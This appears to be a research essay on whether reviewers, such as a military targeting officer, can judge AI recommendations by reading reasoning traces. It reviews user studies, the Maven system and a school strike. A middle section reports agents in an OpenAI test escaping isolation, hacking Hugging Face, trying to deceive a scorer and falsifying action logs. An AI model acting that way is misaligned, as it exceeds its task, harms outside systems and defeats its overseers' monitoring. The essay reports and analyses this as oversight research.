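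Some participants became more doubtful when they saw the model check itself repeatedly, but most who commented said they trusted the reasoning more when they understood it better. The median rating for logical soundness was 5 out of 5 with the blocks and 4 with the other two formats, although all three showed the same reasoning. The difference is small, but it suggests a tidier layout could make a trace more convincing without improving the reasoning. Nearly everyone judged the answers correctly in every format, so the study can't show whether a display helps people catch wrong answers.

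The displays did help readers notice how repetitive the traces were. In the history question, which needed only the number of years between 1410 and 1422, 88.3% of the steps were checking or refinement. One participant said the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. This fits the evidence that models can settle on an answer early in the trace and keep writing.

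Unlike an ordinary summary, this kind of display lets the officer trace every phase back to the original text. But the phases describe what the model was doing, and she wants to know which evidence it used. The remark about the old label would be one sentence inside "exploring a solution", and the summary of that phase could leave it out. An operator could instead ask for the passages to be sorted by the item in the file that they discuss.

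### Odd wording and mixed languages

A trace may also be hard to read because the model did not write it for people. Some models switch languages mid-trace, so a reader who knows only one of them may miss an important sentence. Others leave out words or use their own terms. During an incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) wrote sentences such as "But context state is in model memory, not read transcript automatically". A specialist can work out roughly what this means from the surrounding text, but an officer who has only ten minutes to read the trace might give up.

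Even specialists can misread such wording. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, at first took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' reasoning and messages to mean a stage in a project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name. Their report puts some phrases in angle brackets because they were not sure what the agents had meant. They also noticed that agents seemed to understand short messages from one another that appeared to contain too little information for anyone else to follow.

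Developers can train models to write more clearly. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen3 models to divide their output into labelled parts. The model restates the task, lists the facts it will use, makes a plan and works through it. After answering, it assesses its own work and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10. The list of facts would help the officer, because she could see in seconds whether the old label was on it. One test gave the models a professor's hint that pointed to the right answer. In cases where the middle-sized model had corrected a wrong answer, it acknowledged the hint 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the set of questions, compared with 49% to 80% for a model trained without the labelled parts.

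The evidence that people would find these traces clearer is weaker. Sun and colleagues used another language model, not human readers, to compare them with ordinary traces, and it rated the labelled ones better in most cases. Part of the training also rewarded the model for including the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" in its working. A model can earn that reward by mentioning the list of facts without relying on it, although the judging model rated the smallest model's working as keeping to its list at least 97% of the time. Rewarding the form of the trace also puts some training pressure on its text. OpenAI's warning about hidden intentions concerns stronger supervision than this, but a developer would need to check that the clearer trace was still truthful.

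### How long a trace takes to read

The longest traces from OpenAI's models run to tens of thousands of tokens. If a token is three-quarters of an English word and an adult reads 250 words a minute, the reading time in minutes is

0.75 × tokens / 250 = 0.003 × tokens

At this rate, a trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words and takes an hour.

| Text | Tokens | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
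| Average Claude 3.7 Sonnet trace that disclosed a cue | 1,439 | about 1,100 | 4 minutes |
| Average Claude 3.7 Sonnet trace that omitted the cue | 2,064 | about 1,500 | 6 minutes |
| Average trace of a small DeepSeek model on mathematics | over 15,000 | over 11,000 | 45 minutes |
| A long trace | 20,000 | 15,000 | 1 hour |
| An agent's record of one million tokens | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 50 hours |

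The third row uses a figure that Felder and colleagues cite from other research. The times assume ordinary prose and a reader who never rereads, so they are probably too short for a technical trace. An officer with ten recommendations in a shift, each with a 20,000-token trace, would need ten hours just to read the traces.

She would skim. One participant in the ReTrace study admitted missing useful points in a trace "because I just give up on reading it". She could also search the trace for words such as "label" or "command post", which takes seconds. This works well if she already suspects that the label influenced the model and the model used the word she searches for. The search would miss a phrase such as "the earlier assessment", as well as any influence she had not thought of.

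Working out the links between the sentences in a trace would take far longer than reading them. Levy and colleagues' method compares each sentence with every earlier one except its immediate neighbour, so a trace of *n* sentences has (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 pairs to test, which is 171 pairs for 20 sentences and almost half a million for 1,000. Software can run these tests on an open-weight model, but a person cannot do them by reading the trace.

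### What traces revealed about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of many agents, some escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then studied about 1,300 of the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. The records included the agents' raw traces and actions.

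Wijk and colleagues found from the traces that the agents seemed mainly to want information about the automated scorer, so that they could trick it into giving them a pass. From the break-in alone, an outsider might have guessed that they wanted to steal data or the answers to the test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete. The agents wrote that the scorer would read the record of their actions to check whether they had solved the task in the approved way, and they put much effort into getting around this check, which OpenAI had never set up. Nobody could have learned of this mistaken belief from the agents' actions alone.

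The traces also show that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they expected the results to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not a human reader. The agents showed little interest in altering their traces, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

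OpenAI's own technical report attributes the break-in to the agents' attempts to solve the test, and explains that they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more to the agents than solutions, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. These slightly different accounts may both be true of different agents, but even a thousand traces did not rule out either one.

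There are good reasons to trust the main findings. The investigators could compare the traces with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and with what the agents did next. The same aims recurred across many agents. The attack also took long planning, which models tend to write out. These points give little reason to trust a single trace about a single building, where the model may have followed a simple label without working anything out.

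### What the investigation took

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They could not have read all 1,300 records themselves, because most were very long and many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the records would have taken about 65,000 hours to read, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per record, which OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand, but often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

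Wijk and colleagues report the errors that resulted. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful change as a harmless one, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, thought the first might have been too severe.

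GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the incident and made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had. The results also depended on how they phrased their questions. With a strict search, they found that 20% of agents were interested in falsifying their records, compared with about 50% in earlier, looser searches.

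The investigators do not know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, or why some of them thought Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. They had a little over 90% of the relevant activity, and could not rule out falsified entries too subtle to spot. Their work did not cover how the agents came to behave this way during training. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the traces, so outside readers have to rely on paraphrases for much of the rest.

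### Studying traces afterwards and reading one now

Before they opened the first record, the investigators knew that something had gone wrong. They could look for its causes, compare hundreds of agents, and go back when they found they had misunderstood something, and they substantially revised and expanded their report after the second and third visits. The officer has one trace and does not know whether anything is wrong with the recommendation in front of her. If she misreads the trace, she may not be able to correct the mistake after the strike.

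OpenAI's experience shows that traces help little during an incident if nobody reads them. Its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff found that it came from the agents in the test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and plans to monitor its agents' traces more closely.

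A ministry could use specialists in a similar way without waiting for a disaster. With the help of software, they could read a few hundred traces from past recommendations to see whether the model often writes that it is relying on older labels. An officer who knew that it did could search a trace for such statements in a few seconds.

When deciding, the officer can reasonably use the trace to see which items in the file it mentions, what other possibilities it lists for the building, and whether it includes a reason she would reject. She should be wary of using it to judge how much each item mattered, because people do this badly even with short arithmetic traces. The sentence "so I'll go with it still being one" would be enough to make her stop if the model wrote it and she found it among the other 15,000 words.

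## Do people judge recommendations better when shown reasoning?

The officer needs to accept sound recommendations and reject unsound ones. Experimenters study this kind of choice by giving people answers from a model that is sometimes wrong and counting how many right and wrong answers they accept. Accepting a wrong answer is called *over-reliance*. If a text leads people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, it has made the model more persuasive without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

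In most of these experiments, people who saw reasoning accepted more correct answers, but there was no clear drop in the number of wrong answers they accepted. Doctors seem to resist wrong advice better than volunteers do, though they still follow a good deal of it.

### Five texts compared

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran the experiment closest to the officer's situation. They recruited high school graduates online and asked each to judge whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about these problems but rarely enough to solve them. Four of the answers each person saw were correct and four were incorrect. Participants received a $3 fee plus 25 cents for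 each correct judgement.

Each participant saw one kind of text throughout, with 25 people assigned to each kind:

- the answer only
- the answer and DeepSeek-R1's raw trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words, by GPT-4o mini
- the answer and a one-sided justification by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer and a two-sided text, also by DeepSeek V3, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

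The last column of the table is the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. Someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score about zero.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
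| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided text | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures suggest this is true of one-sided justifications, since people accepted more wrong answers with one than with no text. The figures don't show it for traces, because acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points with a trace while acceptance of wrong ones stayed the same. The trace didn't protect people from wrong answers either, since those who read it still accepted more than half of them.

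The paper also describes the two-sided text as the only one that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. But according to the table, the summary did both too, by smaller amounts.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, because 25 people each judged four right answers and four wrong ones. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 14 points. The trace's effect on right answers is at the edge of that margin. The two-sided text's effect on wrong answers, about 7 points, is well inside it and amounts to roughly seven judgements. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made several judgements and a trusting person will tend to accept most answers. Reliably detecting a real difference of 7 points would have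 required more than 180 people in each group.

The paper also reports a score, F0.5, that penalises accepting wrong answers more heavily than rejecting right ones. It combines precision *P*, the share of accepted answers that were right, with recall *R*, the share of right answers that people accepted:

F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

Palod and colleagues report a score of 0.606 for the two-sided text and 0.589 for the trace. However, they also report that the trace had a precision of 57.9% and a recall of 76.0% (a point higher than in the table above), and the formula gives 0.608 with those values. The trace and the two-sided text therefore score about the same, and both had an overall accuracy of 60.4%.

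The officer always receives reasons with an answer, so the trace should be compared with the one-sided justification rather than with the answer alone. People accepted right answers about as often with the trace as with the justification. They accepted wrong answers 4 percentage points less often with the trace, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody in the study saw both together, as an officer with access to the trace would.

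Participants may also have had too little time to use the trace fully. Palod and colleagues expected the whole study to take about 20 minutes, which leaves two and a half minutes per problem even if the questionnaires took no time. A 1,000-word trace takes about four minutes to read, so many participants probably skimmed.

The wrong answers in this study were also the model's own mistakes in science and mathematics, and the researchers planted no cues, so the study can't show what people do when a trace discloses a bad reason. A bad reason such as "So I'll go with it still being one" may be much easier to act on than a mistake in the middle of an integral.

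### Arguments for and against

The two-sided text is the most promising idea in the study, despite the weak evidence for it. In the command-post case, it might read like this:

> **For:** The roof antenna and the vehicles are consistent with a headquarters.
> **Against:** Hardly anyone goes in or out, and a repair shop could also have an antenna and vehicles.

This restores the doubt that the final justification left out and would give the officer something specific to look into. It may still not mention the old label. The model that writes the two-sided text is given the question and the answer but not the trace, so it can list the label as evidence but has no basis for saying that the label decided the answer.

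The method also produces objections to correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the objections to its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result. Such objections apply to almost any calculation. Objections help a reader only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong, which requires the model to find the actual flaw.

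How much each text helped seemed to depend on what the participant already knew. Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

| Text shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
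| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided text | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they might solve the problem did best with the two-sided text and almost as well with the trace. Those who could not solve it did best with the trace. People who knew the solution judged most accurately with no text and least accurately with the two-sided one. An officer who knows the area and the enemy's habits may be most like this last group, and arguments against a sound answer might talk her out of a correct judgement. But the results for this group probably rest on very few cases, since the percentages for the two-sided and one-sided texts are what 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13 would give.

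The value of any of these texts also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and reviewers accept answers at the rates in the study. With the answer alone, they would accept about 54 of the right recommendations and 5.4 of the 10 wrong ones. With the two-sided text, they would accept about 61 and 4.7. With the trace, they would accept about 68 and 5.4. If a wrong strike is far worse than a missed one, the two-sided text is the best of the three, but it prevents only about 0.7 wrong acceptances per 100 recommendations. In practice, reviewers would learn that the model is usually right and would probably accept more of everything.

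### Texts that seem to explain the answer

After each problem, participants who had seen a text said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided texts, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw traces.

These ratings are nearly the reverse of what the texts could show about how the answer was produced. The trace was the only text DeepSeek-R1 wrote while working out the answer. DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing that answer, wrote the justifications afterwards from the problem and the answer. Readers were asked about faithfulness but rated plausibility.

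Participants' feeling of understanding was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. This suggests that an officer who can't make sense of a trace should count that against the recommendation, but should give much less weight to a sense that everything in it fits.

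### When the reviewer knows something the model does not

The officer may know things that are not in the file, such as a patrol's report that morning that the staff had moved out of the building. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading a model's reasoning.

The researchers asked 752 online volunteers to act as hiring managers. Each participant studied 10 past hiring decisions, then judged 40 job candidates with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the model both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right decision. The model never saw that rating, and the researchers told participants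 so. Participants decided on each candidate alone, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and did not find out which ones were correct.

One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. The other groups also saw brief or extensive reasoning. The table shows how often the final decisions agreed with the model's recommendation, and how much more accurate those decisions were in the second half than in the first.

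| Measure | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, same information as the model | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement, person has an extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group relied on the model less once they had more information than it did, and made better decisions as a result. But in the second half, those who saw reasoning agreed with the model about 4 points more often than those who saw none, and gained 2 to 3 points less from their extra information. These differences are modest, but the groups were large and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

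The accuracy figures may overstate the harm a little. The gain is second-half accuracy minus first-half accuracy, so it shrinks if people do worse in the second half or better in the first. Chen, Gao and Liang say that reasoning brought modest accuracy gains when people and the model had the same information, because the model was then the better judge. With extensive reasoning, agreement in the first half rose by 2 points. If the reasoning only moved people towards the model, first-half accuracy can't have risen by more than that, so at least 1.2 points of the 3.2-point drop in the gain come from lower accuracy in the second half.

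The researchers rewrote Gemini's reasoning for both texts. The longer text was a streamlined narrative with three lines of argument that all led to the recommendation, and the brief one contained only one of them. A raw trace would probably also have contained hesitations and abandoned ideas, which might have made people more cautious. The rewritten texts are closer to the summaries that a commercial API returns, so the warning applies most directly to officers who read such summaries.

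Participants may not have read the reasoning closely. It appeared at 20 words per second, almost five times the ordinary reading speed, and they could decide after five seconds. The brief and extensive versions had nearly the same effect on agreement, which suggests that people responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its content.

The effect remained even though people had to decide alone first. The study had no group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it reduced the effect. An officer who reads the recommendation before forming her own view might be swayed more than these volunteers were.

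### Missing steps and confident wording

Reasoning could still help people if they noticed its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in a model's explanations to see how many readers would notice them. The model was given a picture with a short description of a social situation, judged whether the behaviour was acceptable, and explained why. The researchers left some explanations sound, removed an important step from others, and inserted either a contradiction or an invented detail into the rest. They also varied how confident the wording was. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the judgement and trusted the system.

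| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers noticed most contradictions and inventions but overlooked three-fifths of the missing steps. The true detection rate is probably lower, since 15.5% of readers reported an error in a sound explanation. Readers who missed an error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost as high as readers of sound explanations did. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, the reader overlooked it and still agreed with or trusted the system, about twice the rate for the other flaws.

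The final justification in the command-post case leaves out the old label, so its flaw resembles the kind that is hardest to notice. It may be even harder to notice than the omissions in the study by Park and colleagues, who removed steps that an argument needed. The justification seems complete without the label, so the officer would have to suspect that something unrelated to its logic was missing. The study's participants were also asked directly about errors, and the officer may not be.

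Missing steps were also the most common flaw in explanations that models wrote without any tampering. Park and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 check explanations by six models, including itself, and it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them. Two people reviewed a sample of its decisions and agreed on 92%. Some omissions may be harmless, because a writer can reasonably leave out what is obvious.

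Confident wording made readers less critical. They reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with cautious wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% of those with neutral wording, and 40.5% of those with confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt"). Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations, so they probably include the sound ones, and part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The effect was largest when the error was a missing step.

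The study was about moral judgements, on which people often have an opinion before they read the reasons. Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, and both were lower when readers reported an error. Finding an error may have made people disagree, or people who already disagreed may have looked harder for one. The second possibility is worrying because an officer who already believes the building is a command post would have no reason to look for errors in a recommendation that matches her belief.

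### Links to the evidence

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that links to sources were more useful than explanations. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in 9 of those the participant submitted the same wrong answer, with average confidence above 6 out of 7. The researchers then asked participants to try follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 tasks, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. An officer who asks a model for further explanation may therefore become more confident in her decision without improving it.

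In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations came from real AI products.

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources also made them more likely to follow right answers, but by less, and made them less likely to follow wrong ones. Only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people followed those answers less often than wrong answers with no explanation. Reasoning can thus expose a mistake if it visibly contradicts itself.

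*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that citations made physicians more likely to follow a language model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The 46 physicians were right in 70.8% of cases unaided and 82.6% with the model's help. When a physician had been right alone and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. That rate was 92% if the wrong advice had no supporting citation and 35% if it had one. Physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without.

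The two studies are not directly comparable because Kim and colleagues decided at random which answers had sources, whereas the physician study sorted the model's advice by whether a citation supported it. Wrong advice that a real citation supports may be more convincing in itself. A link also protects readers only if they open it and find that the source does not support the claim. In the first part of Kim and colleagues' study, participants checked sources in 30 tasks and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 4 of them.

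In the command-post case, links to this week's images would only confirm the justification's claims about the antenna and the vehicles. Readers can use links to catch false statements about the file, but not to discover that the model relied on something the justification omits.

### Radiologists and other doctors

Almost all the people in these experiments were volunteers with no training in the task. The officer is a professional, and the best evidence on professionals comes from medicine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years in medicine, to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without a model. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation,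 a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step text were right most often: 12.2 percentage points more often than those without a model, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped the radiologists judge when to follow the model.

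Their figures on wrong advice do not support this explanation well. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong, and the figures for the ranked list refer to the first diagnosis listed.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists matched a right diagnosis | Radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis |
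|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about as often when shown step-by-step reasoning as when shown little or no explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they matched it slightly more often if the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) than if it was right (90.8%). Radiologists who were checking the reasoning carefully would probably have hesitated more over faulty explanations.

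Part of the advantage came from more accurate diagnoses by the model. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning led it to the right diagnosis in one more case out of 20 (5 percentage points), and a radiologist could gain most of that by following its advice without reading the reasons. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with little or no explanation, a non-significant difference. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where advice mattered most. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured the step-by-step text.

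The ranked list did badly when the model was wrong, even though it offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. Each entry also came with a reason in its favour, whereas a two-sided text gives reasons against the model's answer. An officer who sees "command post, repair shop, warehouse" in order of likelihood may treat the list as complete and pick the top entry.

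These radiologists saw about 190 words of reasoning, which GPT-4 wrote as part of its answer at the researchers' request. It was closer to a long final justification than to a raw trace, which none of them saw. A radiologist can also compare 190 words with the scan in a minute or two, but could not do that with a 15,000-word trace.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had no reasoning to read, so the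 study shows how a recommendation alone can influence people after a series of correct ones. An officer whose system has been right all week could be influenced in the same way.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This may partly explain why the radiologists followed fewer than a third of the wrong diagnoses, except when they saw the ranked list, while Palod and colleagues' volunteers accepted about half of the wrong answers. The radiologists had a scan to look at, but the volunteers mostly couldn't solve the problems they were given. The officer is somewhere between the two, because she can look at the images herself but they may not settle what the building is.

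Experts also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not significant. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, too, the model alone did better than every group of radiologists. A text that only made the officer more doubtful would also lead her to reject more recommendations that are sound.

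### What people check in ordinary use

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are studying their decisions. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead examined 489,283 real exchanges between people and chatbots from two public datasets. In 368,644 of them, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had replied to it. A language model classified 28.7% of those replies as asking for evidence or confirmation, or disputing the answer. In the rest, users carried on without visible doubt.

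These records can't show whether a user opened a link or looked something up elsewhere, so the real rate of checking may be higher. They also don't show whether the checking succeeded. Most of the conversations probably had much lower stakes than a strike, and people who share their conversations publicly may not be typical users.

Chatbot answers appealed to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of these exchanges but included a web address in only 1.33%, which left users little to check. A justification that cites "military communications" without pointing to a particular image or report is similarly hard to check.

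Biswas and Lin found inconsistent results for visible reasoning. In one collection of conversations, reasoning text in the chatbot's response was more strongly associated with users disputing the answer than with users asking for support. In the other, the reverse was true. The collections cover different chatbots and users and preserve different parts of each conversation, and Biswas and Lin could not separate these differences from the effect of the reasoning. Their results therefore don't give firm reason to expect that showing reasoning makes people check answers more or less.

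Checking also varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, more than 70% of those exchanges contained a request for support or a dispute. Much of the variation was between conversations, and the order of exchanges within them mattered less. If military reviewers behave the same way, an average rate of checking could hide the difference between those who question almost everything and those who approve whatever they are shown.

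## How can a reviewer check a targeting recommendation?

Some military reviewers already work with software like the officer's. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops and the US government owns. It combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and maps in one interface for analysts and commanders. Officials and journalists have named several of the language models inside it, but their accounts do not describe what reasoning its users can read.

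### The models inside Maven

When the United States began its air war on Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven was running Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites Washington Post and Guardian reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The reports attribute this work to Maven as a whole, so Claude's share is unclear.

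The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). Earlier that month the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael did not say whether these models propose targets or only help with the reading.

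Other models may join them. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* carries a Reuters report that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, have agreed to put their products on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. The report adds that troops use AI for planning, logistics and targeting, but it does not say which models they use for any of these tasks. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that NATO has also bought Maven and declared it fully ready in June 2026, but it names no language model.

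Descriptions of the interface give little detail. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the Pentagon's chief AI officer, describes how Maven's users identify targets, weigh their options and track outcomes without switching systems, but does not mention model reasoning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list six functions that define this kind of software, such as taking in data and generating suggestions, but showing how a suggestion came about is not among them. They acknowledge that classification limits what they know about systems in use. The Pentagon has since renamed its AI office, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged it to publish more about the new one.

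A Maven user might therefore see a raw trace, a summary, a justification or only the recommendation. Given OpenAI's defaults, a justification seems most likely, unless Palantir turned on summaries or the Pentagon negotiated for more access.

### Two thousand targets in four days

Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours, as Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. That averages one target every 2.9 minutes. No single reviewer worked at that pace, because staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand and many people worked at once. The accounts do not give staffing numbers, but if, hypothetically, 20 officers had been on duty throughout and had divided the targets equally, each would have had 58 minutes per target. If every target had needed four of those officers in turn, each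 officer would have had about 14 minutes per target.

Preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each one serves the aims of the operation, used to take staff hours. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that, before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people with Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Their comparison does not measure how many of the targets were wrong. The smaller staff also means that far fewer people who might recognise a mistake look at each target.

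Officials cited in Terrill's paper say Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At a page a minute for eight hours a day, reading it all would take 12,500 people. A recommendation therefore probably rests on some text that no person has read.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, says humans will always make the final decision on what to strike. That would be true even if a reviewer made the decision in a few minutes, using material that software had selected and condensed for her.

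### A school with an old classification

One of the strikes on the first day closely resembled the officer's invented case. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. US intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. According to people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, Maven still had the old classification and recommended the site as a target.

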